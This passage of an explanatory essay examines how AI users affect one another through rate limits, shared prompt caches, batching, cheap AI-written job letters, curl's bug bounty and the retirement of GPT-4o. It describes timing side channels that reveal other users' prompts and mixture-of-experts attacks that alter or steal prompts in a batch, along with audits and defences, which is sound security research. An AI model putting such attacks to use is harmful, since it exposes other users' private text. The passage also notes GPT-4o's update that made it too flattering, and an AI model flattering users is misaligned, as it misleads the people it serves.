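Heavy users can fairly reply that they paid for a $200 plan Anthropic offered and used it as the software allowed. Anthropic set the price and the limits, and decided how many computers to rent and how many subscriptions to sell. Any other subscribers who had slow service could reasonably blame Anthropic.

The reply is strongest when a provider advertised something it later took away. In *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, a thread on a Google forum, subscribers to the top plan of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained that the plan's description promised no weekly limit, but the tool's Claude models showed a two-day wait. One later wrote that Google had changed the description to "Highest weekly rate limits". People who had chosen the plan because it promised no weekly limit did not get what they paid for, however much computing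 they used.

Claude subscribers have a weaker claim to unlimited use, because their plans already had five-hour limits. Anthropic also gave a month's notice of the weekly caps, so anyone who paid monthly could leave before the caps began. It gave no such notice of the March 2026 change, which people discovered while working. The reply doesn't cover people who shared accounts or resold access, because Anthropic's rules forbade both.

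Amodei's growth figures make the shortage look less like negligence. Planning for tenfold growth was already ambitious, and a company that rented enough computers for eightyfold growth could have gone bankrupt if that growth didn't come. Still, Anthropic could have stopped selling new subscriptions until it had enough capacity, but it chose to keep selling them and limit how much existing subscribers could use.

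A customer who is entirely within her rights still adds 0.9 seconds to other people's waits at a load of 90, and under a flat fee she pays nothing extra for it. Only the provider can see the load, so it is the right party to set a price or a limit, and heavy users are right to expect it to do so before they subscribe.

### What users gain from one another

Other users also make the service cheaper, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training cost a hypothetical $1 billion, each subscriber's share would be $100 with 10 million subscribers and $10 with 100 million. Any saving the provider passes on reaches users through the price, so it is a pecuniary effect and not an external benefit.

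Sharing computers can also make the service faster. If both the load and the capacity of the simple queue double, to 180 and 200, the mean time falls from 0.1 seconds to 0.05, although the server is as busy as before. Large pools absorb random bursts better because one person's surge is more likely to coincide with someone else's pause. Newcomers therefore provide an external benefit, since they speed up the service for existing users without being paid for it. But this depends on the provider adding computers as quickly as it adds users. If the load doubles from 45 to 90 while capacity stays at 100, the mean time rises more than fivefold.

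## Leaks and interference through shared caches and batches

When two requests begin with the same text, a provider can process that text once, store the result and reuse it. This is called prompt caching, and it makes answers faster and cheaper. But if strangers share the stored results, an unusually fast answer can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. Requests processed in the same batch can also change one another's answers.

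### Why a repeated opening is faster

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CACHEPRUNE*, explain that it gives each token a key, used to judge how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information later tokens may need. Keys and values are lists of numbers, and engineers call the large arrays that hold them tensors. For the token at position *t*, each layer of the model computes a weighted average of values:

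output_t = Σ w_ts · v_s, summed over all s ≤ t, with w_ts ∝ e^(q_t · k_s / √d)

Here *k_s* and *v_s* are the key and value of token *s*, *q_t* is a third list used to measure how relevant each key is to token *t*, and *d* is the number of entries in each key.

The sum stops at *t*, so later text can't affect the keys and values of earlier tokens. If two requests start with the same 2,000 tokens, the model would compute the same keys and values for those tokens both times. A server that has stored them can skip to the point where the requests differ. Reuse is harder for a passage in the middle of a request, because its keys and values also depend on everything before it.

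Caching can save a lot of time and money. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that a small model took 149.6 milliseconds to start answering a prompt with a 2,119-token opening, but 32.8 milliseconds when the server had already stored the opening. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says caching can cut this wait by up to 80 percent, and OpenAI currently discounts reused input by up to 95 percent.

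Long openings are common because chat software resends its instructions and the conversation so far with every message. Most people therefore benefit from their own earlier requests. If the provider lets users share the cache, they also get faster answers when someone else has already sent the same opening. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which up to 30 percent of requests repeated an opening that a different user had sent.

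### What a fast answer can reveal

To learn something from a shared cache, a person has to guess how someone else's prompt begins. If the answer starts quickly, the guess was probably right. This differs from leaking a memorised conversation because it involves no training and the model never repeats the other person's text. The leak is also temporary, because providers delete stored openings after anywhere from minutes to about a day.

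How much someone can learn depends on how predictable the text is. Addagada points out that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, stores text in blocks of 16 tokens. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, an unknown block has about 10⁸³ possible contents, so nobody could find it by guessing. But if a bank's software uses the same template for every request and changes only an eight-digit account number, there are at most 100 million possibilities. Someone who already suspects a particular number has only one to check. The leak is therefore a bigger danger to a customer whose details go into a template than to someone writing a long personal letter.

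Prompts often contain personal details, though estimates vary. Pennas and colleagues ran an automated detector on four public collections of prompts and found personal information in 19 to 76 percent of the prompts, depending on the collection. The detector seems to count names and dates whether or not they are private. One of the researchers' examples is a request to summarise an article on Barack Obama's visit to Berlin.

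### The audit of 17 providers

In September and October 2024, Stanford researchers tested 17 commercial providers for this leak (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*). They sent each provider long strings of random letters and compared the response time for a string whose opening they had already sent with that for a new string. They repeated this 250 times. They then ran the test between separate accounts to see whether one customer's request sped up another's.

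"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache among all customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search, not the chat model tested. The chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared a cache only within a customer's own organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

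Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting how their caches worked. OpenAI fixed the search model. OpenAI says it does not share prompt caches between organisations, and Microsoft says it does not share them between Azure subscriptions. According to Pennas and colleagues, Anthropic has since narrowed cache sharing from the organisation to the workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account.

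The audit showed that the leak existed but did not show that anyone had exploited it. The researchers looked only for text they had sent themselves. They tried to recover an unknown prompt piece by piece but could not do it reliably, partly because each guess enters the cache and distorts the next measurement. They might also have missed some caches. DeepSeek had one that did not show up in its response times, although that cache kept each user's text separate.

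### Customers who share an intermediary's account

Separating customers works only if the provider can tell them apart. Some people reach models through a gateway, a service that passes their requests on to many providers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested the gateway OpenRouter in November and December 2025. By default, OpenRouter sends its users' requests under its own account, so they all appear to the provider to come from one customer.

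| Provider | Used directly | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with users' own provider accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Reuse in every test that returned a count | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Clear difference in response times | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Reuse in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

Groq reports how many tokens came from the cache to help with billing, and this number revealed that the cache was shared. Response times did not reveal it, so making every answer equally fast would not have fixed the problem.

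Fahey tested one model at each provider, using random text. OpenRouter acknowledged his report, but he does not describe a fix. The leak could occur without carelessness by OpenRouter or the providers. The providers kept their own customers apart, but the requests OpenRouter forwarded did not tell them which of its users had sent each one. Fahey suggests that gateways pass on an identifier for each user so that providers can separate them.

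### The cost of keeping users apart

Giving each user a separate cache closes the leak but throws away the work that strangers could have reused. The average wait before an answer starts is

h · T_cached + (1 − h) · T_new

where *h* is the share of requests whose opening is already in the cache. Suppose that 40 percent of requests repeat the user's own text and another 30 percent repeat only a stranger's. With Addagada's timings, the average wait is 68 milliseconds if everyone shares and 103 if nobody does.

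No one reading a chatbot's reply would notice the extra 35 milliseconds, but the provider now has to process twice as many prompt openings from scratch, and customers eventually pay for the added computing. With long documents, the delay becomes obvious. Wu and colleagues found that the reply to a 10,000-token prompt could take up to 14 times as long to start when users could not share a cache.

The benefit of sharing a cache depends on what people send. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users rarely write long identical openings. Wu and colleagues found much more shareable text in prompts that included retrieved documents. The user's own words made up only 8.8 percent of the text, and an automated detector marked 2.3 percent of those words as sensitive, or about 0.2 percent of the whole prompt. Both can be right, because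 a companion chatbot and a tool that searches a public library receive very different prompts.

Given these numbers, one compromise is for people to share ordinary text and keep sensitive text to themselves. Wu and colleagues built a system that reuses passages from anywhere in a prompt, except for words that a detector has marked as private. Answers started up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing. However, private words that the detector misses can still be shared, and the remaining text can sometimes reveal the words that were held back.

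Addagada proposes sharing everything up to the point where a user's own details begin. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, he estimates a wait of 41.2 milliseconds. The share of the benefit that survives is then

(149.6 − 41.2) / (149.6 − 32.8) ≈ 93 percent

This is a calculation from his timings, not a test of a working system, and somebody still has to decide where the private part starts. In a chatbot, the provider could often decide this easily, because its instructions come first and are the same for everybody. A stranger who finds those instructions in the cache learns only that people are using the chatbot.

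Pennas and colleagues built CacheSolidarity, a system that doesn't need to judge what is private. It records who first sent each piece of text. When a second person reuses a piece, the system marks it, and other people can't reuse the first sender's text beyond that piece. In tests, this allowed up to 70 percent more reuse than full separation and cut the initial wait by up to 30 percent. It left about 4 percent of prompts unprotected, mainly because someone who guesses correctly on the first try gets a fast answer before the system has marked anything. Pennas and colleagues say that only full separation is reliable for people who need complete security.

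They also found that the leak fades on a busy server, because queuing delays hide the time the cache saves. Anthropic did not let Claude's subscribers share a cache, but if it had, congestion at peak hours would have made it harder for them to spy on one another this way.

### Trying to hide the time saved

Gu and colleagues also mentioned the option of delaying fast answers until they look like slow ones. Users would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computing and could perhaps charge less. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows why this doesn't work on ordinary servers. A server that skips some work starts on the next request sooner, so all the requests waiting in the queue finish earlier. In one experiment, reusing a 1,024-token opening made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. A snoop can therefore time her own later requests instead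 of the delayed answer.

Sun and Xiao measure the leak by how much better than chance someone can tell whether a given text was in the cache:

advantage = P(answers "yes" | text was there) − P(answers "yes" | text was not there)

An advantage of 0 means guessing, and 1 means perfect knowledge. On a single server replaying real traffic at up to half its capacity, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Adding random delays to every response helped only when the delays were very long. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 required an average delay of about 10 times the time saved, which was between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response in the tests.

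Sun and Xiao also tested CacheSolidarity and got an advantage of about 0.98 on the first reuse of another user's text. CacheSolidarity's marks leaked information too, because they showed where another user's request had stopped matching. These results are compatible with the claim that CacheSolidarity protects about 96 percent of prompts, because Sun and Xiao tested whether an attacker could confirm a text she already had, while Pennas and colleagues tested whether she could work out a secret she didn't know.

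The danger to users of real services is harder to judge. Sun and Xiao did not test a live service, and their method did much worse when requests were divided among several servers without regard to what was in their caches. With four such servers, the advantage for a 1,024-token text dropped to between 0.02 and 0.11. Even with an accurate test, rare texts are hard to find with confidence. If only one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, Sun and Xiao can guarantee only that a positive result is right at least 14 percent of the time.

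Their most general result applies to any design. Suppose that a user's benefit from faster answers can vary by at most *R*, that *k* other accounts have sent a certain text, and that the provider allows nobody an advantage above ε. Then the average amount the user gains from those accounts having sent that text is at most

R · k · ε

If *R* is one second and the provider limits the advantage to 0.01, the user can gain at most 10 milliseconds on average when one other account has sent the text, and at most 200 milliseconds when 20 have. At the same level of privacy, the user can therefore gain more from a text that many people send, which is one reason to share popular public documents before rare private ones.

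When ε is zero, the gain is zero. For this kind of sharing, the external benefit and the leak both come from the same quick answer, which saves one person time and lets another draw a conclusion. A provider could in principle hide all reuse, keep the saved computing for itself, and pass some of the savings on through lower prices for everyone. But it would have to pad its servers' timing to cover every possible reuse, and in less than a minute of a busy period, the padding could outweigh the saving from reusing one 1,024-token text.

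Sun and Xiao recommend keeping separate caches for groups that don't trust one another, and offering wider sharing only as an option, with the leak clearly disclosed. That seems right for confidential work. A law firm would pay for separation, while a hobbyist asking about a public manual may prefer the discount for sharing. If a provider separates everyone, the hobbyist pays for protection she doesn't need, but she is safe without having to understand the leak.

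### Why the size of a batch changes an answer

Other people's requests can also affect what a model writes. Even with random word choice switched off, a model may give different answers to the same prompt. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause was varying batch size, which changes with the number of requests on a server (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had blamed processors that finish their parts of a calculation in an unpredictable order.

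Batch size matters because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that chips split up long sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the order of addition. The real errors are far smaller, but they can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks next, and all the text after that word may then differ.

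Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. This is a second-hand account of Thinking Machines' work, and Morph sells code-editing models. Caches can also change outputs. Gu and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's search model usually returned very slightly different numbers when it responded fast enough to suggest that it was reusing cached work, possibly because the cache stored keys and values with less precision.

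This can happen without malice, and there is no reason to think the altered answers are worse on average. Most chatbot users would never notice, because chatbots normally choose words with some randomness. But the variation is a nuisance for a researcher trying to repeat an experiment or a programmer trying to reproduce a bug. Thinking Machines published replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and LMSYS built them into its SGLang software. Morph puts the extra cost of fully repeatable output at about 34 percent. Since few people need it, it is better to offer it as an option than to charge everyone for it.

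### When requests compete inside the model

In some models, the other requests in a batch can do more than change the rounding. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This lets a very large model use only a small part of itself at a time. To keep the work even, some designs limit how many tokens an expert accepts from each batch:

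capacity = c × (tokens in the batch × experts per token) / number of experts

where *c* is the amount of slack. With 64 tokens, eight experts, one expert per token and no slack (*c* = 1), each expert has room for eight tokens. If a stranger's request fills all eight places in the expert that suits your token best, the model may send your token to another expert or let it skip that step. Your answer can then change because of what the stranger wrote.

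Researchers at Google DeepMind demonstrated two attacks on such designs in 2024. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in a toy experiment that hostile requests could change a model's output for harmless requests in the same batch. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, they and Nicholas Carlini used the competition for places to recover another user's prompt from a two-layer model. That attack required a design in which experts choose their tokens from the whole batch. Sun and Xiao note that it also assumed the attacker knew the model's weights and controlled the victim's batch.

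An ordinary customer of a commercial service has neither advantage, because the provider's software forms batches from whatever requests arrive and the weights of the leading commercial models are secret. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated either attack on a live service. But providers rarely publish how their models assign tokens to experts, so outsiders can't rule out that some are vulnerable.

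The provider can remove the competition by giving every expert room for all the tokens that might be routed to it, or by applying the limit to each request separately. Both waste computing capacity, because some experts will then have more work than others, and the chips running the less busy experts will sit idle until the others finish.

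## Effects that reach other users through the outside world

People can also affect one another's use of AI without changing a model, its rules or its servers. If thousands of job applicants have chatbots write their letters, employers may stop trusting letters, and the chatbots become less useful to the next applicant. The effects on job applications, reports of software flaws and the variety of people's writing all reach other users, while some other effects, such as the harm Grok's users did to people in photographs, fall mainly on people who may not use AI at all. It is less clear whether the effects on other users depend on sharing a model or would be the same if each person used a different one.

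### Why a tailored letter carried information

An employer can't directly see how able an applicant is. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly action can reveal it, provided that the action costs able people less. Suppose that a tailored letter improves an applicant's prospects by an amount worth $20. Writing it takes $10 worth of a strong applicant's time, because she quickly understands the job, and $30 worth of a weak applicant's. Only strong applicants will write one, so the employer can infer that anyone who sends a tailored letter is strong. In general, the letter separates the two groups when

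c_strong < B < c_weak

where *B* is the benefit of sending the letter and each *c* is the cost of writing it. If a chatbot cuts both costs to a few cents, everybody sends a tailored letter and it no longer tells the employer anything.

Each applicant still has a reason to use the chatbot. Suppose ten people apply for a job, two of them strong, and the employer picks at random from those who sent a tailored letter. The strong applicants always send one, but the weak ones send one only with a chatbot's help.

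| Weak applicants using a chatbot | Chance of the job for each tailored letter | Chance that the employer hires a strong applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 17% | 33% |
| 8 | 10% | 20% |

The first weak applicant to use a chatbot raises her chance of being chosen from zero to 33 percent. Once all eight weak applicants use one, each has a 10 percent chance, the same as if the employer chose at random. But anyone who stopped using it would fall back to zero as long as the employer still expected a tailored letter. Each new user therefore gains, but makes the tool less valuable to existing users and reduces the strong applicants' chances.

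### What happened on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications for them. They compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

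The researchers had Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, score how well each proposal fitted the job on nine points, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job description. If a proposal was nearly identical to another by the same person, they set its scores for tailoring to zero. They measured effort by the time between a freelancer's first click on a job and her application.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring to the job improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26. Better-tailored proposals also tended to take more effort, and effort predicted whether she would complete the job successfully. After ChatGPT, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the AI tool that Freelancer.com added in April 2023, better tailoring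 went with less effort.

These comparisons don't show which freelancers lost work. Employers may also have changed what they outsourced, and freelancers may have become more productive. To isolate the effect of proposals, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market using data from before ChatGPT. They inferred each applicant's ability and costs from her price and effort, then simulated the same market with no written proposals.

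| Outcome | Estimated change without proposals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Freelancers' overall gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' overall gain from the market | Up by less than 1% |

The most able freelancers lose partly because employers have little else to judge ability by. Visible facts such as ratings explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Competition also shifts toward price, which hurts able freelancers because their costs tend to be somewhat higher. Employers lose almost nothing, because they pay lower wages to the weaker workers they hire.

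The 19 and 14 percent figures describe a hypothetical market in which proposals reveal nothing to employers. In practice, some proposals may still be informative. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer.com, also found that cover letters had become less informative, but found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed. That conflicts somewhat with the simulated 5 percent fall in wages, but not with the main result, because employers can fill as many jobs as before while choosing different people.

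Applicants also compete for employers' attention. The average job in Galdin and Silbert's sample drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after, and each application's chance of success fell to 45 percent of its earlier level. ChatGPT probably contributed by making applications easier to write, though the site also had many more newcomers.

Some applicants benefit from chatbots. Galdin and Silbert put the correlation between proposals and ability at 0.55, which means that proposals accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in ability (0.55² ≈ 0.30). A good programmer who writes poor English may have lost work to a worse programmer who writes well, and a chatbot helps her compete. Freelancers also save time, but not much on this site, where the median application took 42 seconds even before ChatGPT. A letter for a permanent job usually takes far longer, so applicants could save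 more time there, and employers could lose more information about them.

The same thing would happen if applicants used different chatbots, because each would still send a tailored letter that took little effort to write. Sharing one model could even slow the damage, because employers might learn to recognise the phrases it often uses and discount letters that contain them.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

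A detailed report of a software flaw, like a tailored letter, used to be a sign of effort, because writing a convincing one took skill and time. When that changed, the people who maintain curl, a free tool for transferring data over networks, had to deal with the consequences. SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* reports that curl is on more than 30 billion devices, so most people who use a chatbot probably also depend on it.

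From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. During 2025 it received a growing number of worthless AI-written reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, dissects one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. He ended the payments on 31 January 2026, and his post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He told the Swedish news site Elektroniktidningen, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the project had to slow the reports "in order not to drown", and he hoped that ending the payments would remove some of the incentive to send them.

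A reporter who cares only about money will send a report when

pR > c

where *p* is the chance that it earns a reward, *R* is the reward and *c* is the cost of producing the report. With a hypothetical $1,000 reward and a report that takes $50 worth of work, it is worth sending only if *p* is above 5 percent. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, one chance in 2,000 is enough.

Checking a report remains expensive. In his slides, Stenberg quotes the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a large business application, which cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check. A company that scans its own code pays for both, but someone who sends findings to curl leaves the checking to its maintainers.

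Careful researchers who used AI lost the reward too. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, noted that AI tools had helped find all three vulnerabilities curl was then preparing to announce. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. But Joshua Rogers, who is well known for finding bugs with AI, thought ending the bounty was a great idea.

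curl could have asked for a refundable deposit instead. With the same numbers, a $50 deposit that people forfeit on a bad report would raise the break-even chance to about 4.8 percent, nearly what it was before AI. Confident researchers could still have earned rewards, but a deposit would also have put off people who couldn't spare the money or weren't sure what they had found.

### What happened after the payments stopped

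By April the worthless reports had almost disappeared, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he credits better AI tools more than the end of the bounty, and points out that many other projects saw the same change. Curl's disclosure policy still rules out any reward.

Curl kept receiving security reports without paying for them. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and about 15 or 16 percent described real vulnerabilities. This weakens the case for paying people to look for flaws, since bounties are meant to pay for work that few people would otherwise do. It also means that the supply of good reports did not noticeably fall when careful researchers lost their payments.

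Accurate reports can still overload the people who read them. In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from an Anthropic scanning service it had asked to join. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five of them and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Most of the findings were useful, but few were urgent, and no user seemed to have run into the problems.

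The maintainers have responded to the load with rules that also affect people who cause no trouble:

- They stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers who pay for support, according to OpenNET's *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях*.
- In October they limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time. *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) says this applies whether or not people use AI.
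- Since 26 October they have handled reports of low and medium severity in public so that more people can help. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws before users get the fix.

But people who use curl also get safer software without paying for it. SC Media reports that one update fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including six that the security company AISLE had found with AI-assisted analysis. The oldest, in the code since March 2001, could let a program keep using an existing connection after its security credentials had changed. Nobody had confirmed an attack that used any of the 18. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that refusing all AI-assisted reports would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws.

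The flood doesn't require a shared model, since any capable one makes reports easy to produce, but sharing matters more for duplicates. curl can receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row, and Stenberg attributes duplicates to several people running the same tools. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and ten people each report 20. If they all use the same tool and it always finds the same 20, the maintainers get 200 reports of 20 flaws. If each person's tool finds a random 20, the 200 reports cover about 89 flaws. Real tools fall somewhere between these extremes, but a wider variety of models would probably give maintainers more new information for the same amount of reading.

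### When writing and ideas become more alike

AI can also make people's work more similar even when it makes each person's work better. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by people who were offered ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. A writer who wants to stand out therefore gains less from the tool when others use it too.

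Signs of convergence have appeared outside experiments. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research showing that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in people's spontaneous speech within two years of its release. Training on human feedback may be one reason models favour these words. But the increased use of a few words doesn't show that people's ideas have become more alike.

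Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out mathematically when writing styles converge. They describe each writer's style as a set of probabilities, such as how often she chooses one word or sentence structure over another. In one version of their model, a writer's style changes each time she uses the AI:

p_new = (1 − α) p_old + α [(1 − λ) r + λ q]

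Here *p* is her style, *r* is the style she prefers and *q* is the AI's style. The constant α sets how quickly she changes, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly she conforms to the AI. If the AI's style stays fixed and α is above zero, she ends up at

p = (1 − λ) r + λ q

For example, suppose a formal writer prefers contractions 10 percent of the time, a casual writer prefers them 50 percent of the time, and the AI uses them 60 percent of the time. If λ is 0.5 for both writers, they end up at 35 and 55 percent, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. If λ is 0.9, they end up at 55 and 59 percent, only 4 points apart. When λ is the same for everyone, the final gap is 1 − λ times the original gap. The speed of change, α, doesn't affect where they end up.

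In this version, diversity therefore survives unless everyone fully adopts the AI's style. Employers, reviewers and readers can raise λ by rewarding polished, standard prose.

Retraining the AI on its users' writing doesn't necessarily make matters worse. If both writers count equally in the training data, the AI's rate of contractions settles at 30 percent. With λ at 0.5, the writers end up at 20 and 40 percent. Retraining has moved the common style closer to what the two writers prefer, but the gap between them is still 20 points. Personalised models can preserve more variety because each one also learns from its own user's writing, but they do less to preserve it if their updates come mostly from everyone's writing combined.

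Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how far to conform, and find that they may conform more than is best for the group. Suppose that adopting the AI's style makes an article clearer, which is worth $5 to its writer, but costs her $1 in lost individuality. It also makes reading slightly duller for 1,000 other people, which costs them a cent each, or $10 in total. The writer conforms because she gains $4, but the group, including her, loses $6. The group would gain if the clearer article also saved each reader two cents' worth of time, and Thejaswi and colleagues accept that shared conventions can make writing easier to understand.

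The results come from mathematics and simulations with artificial data, and they concern style rather than ideas. They show what could make writing converge, but they don't measure how much it has converged. The most useful next step would be to measure λ in real writers, since a value of 0.1 would have little effect, while 0.9 would remove most differences in style.

Sharing a model matters more to sameness than it does to job letters. If the two writers use different AIs, with styles *q₁* and *q₂*, the same formula gives a final gap of

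(1 − λ)(r₂ − r₁) + λ(q₂ − q₁)

Suppose λ is 0.5, the formal writer's AI uses contractions 20 percent of the time, and the casual writer's AI uses them 60 percent of the time. The final gap between the writers is then 40 points, the same as before either used AI. If their AIs instead use contractions 55 and 60 percent of the time, the gap is only 22.5 points, close to the 20 points with one shared model. Competing providers therefore protect variety only if their models differ in ways that suit different people. Xie and Alanwar cite research that gives some reason to doubt that they do. It found that alignment, the training that fits a model to human preferences, narrows the range of concepts a model expresses, and that none of the models studied matched the diversity of a human population.

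## The dispute over withdrawing GPT-4o

Someone who likes an unusual style of chatbot can use it only while a provider offers it. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Some of those users said they were losing a friend or a creative partner. Most other users had moved to newer models, and OpenAI gave that as one of its reasons for removing GPT-4o. These other users had not misused the model or slowed it down.

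### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and an update in April 2025 made the model too flattering. In early August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which used a router to choose among several models for each request. OpenAI began testing the safety router a month later. Altman had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Many users complained that they had lost a favourite model and any control over which model answered them.

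Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that free users had lost it permanently. Altman said OpenAI would consider how many people used the model when deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). From then on, each subscriber's access depended partly on how many others kept using GPT-4o.

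OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement on 29 January, two weeks in advance. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's warmth. It said newer models now had better personalities and more support for creative work, the vast majority of use had shifted to GPT-5.2, and retiring old models let it concentrate on those most people used. OpenAI did not say what GPT-4o cost to run, and it did not mention the model's history of flattery or the lawsuits that blame ChatGPT's warmth.

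It is hard to tell how many people 0.1 percent represents. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. But ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month, and if half of them used it on a given day, the number would be about 450,000. People who chose GPT-4o only occasionally would add to that number.

The 0.1 percent figure may also understate demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted all users and one in 20 had a paid plan, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice, which is still a small minority.

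Developers could still use a version of GPT-4o in their own software, but fans considered it a poor substitute for a chattier version they had lost, according to a Wired report relayed in The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. OpenAI also planned to switch off the oldest developer version on 23 October, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that the others will follow in January 2027.

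A similar dispute began in November over GPT-5.6. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) describes users mourning the model and calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Some attachment to a familiar model may therefore be common, regardless of GPT-4o's particular qualities.

### What the protesters said they were losing

Some protesters valued GPT-4o for help with their work, and others for its company. One Reddit user quoted by Mint valued it for both. They called it "my creative partner", said it let them think and explore in a way no other model had, and credited it with a renewed will to live. Someone else described "losing a friend who actually listened". There were also complaints that GPT-5.2 was patronising and tried to calm people down when they didn't need it.

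Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week in August 2025 when GPT-4o first went offline. According to The Hans India, users called the model more than a tool in about a third of the posts and described it as a companion in 22 percent. People who post about a loss are probably more attached than those who don't, so these views may have been less common among GPT-4o users as a whole. A petition to keep the model gathered more than 20,000 signatures.

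Two clinicians who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez found the attachment unsurprising. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist, compared it with the bonds people form with dogs, cars and houses. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist, said that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, but that losing it might feel to some like losing a close friend. Neither was reporting a study of GPT-4o's users.

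As a substitute, OpenAI offered base styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the protesters also changed the chatbot for people who had never protested. But many protesters did not think a control could add warmth. One noted that every model can say "I love you", but wrote, "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

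Researchers could test that claim by having former users talk to GPT-4o and to a newer model set to be warm, without telling them which was which. If the users couldn't tell the two apart, or liked both equally, better settings would solve most of the problem. If they reliably preferred GPT-4o, they would have lost something that the settings don't provide.

### A default that costs nothing to change

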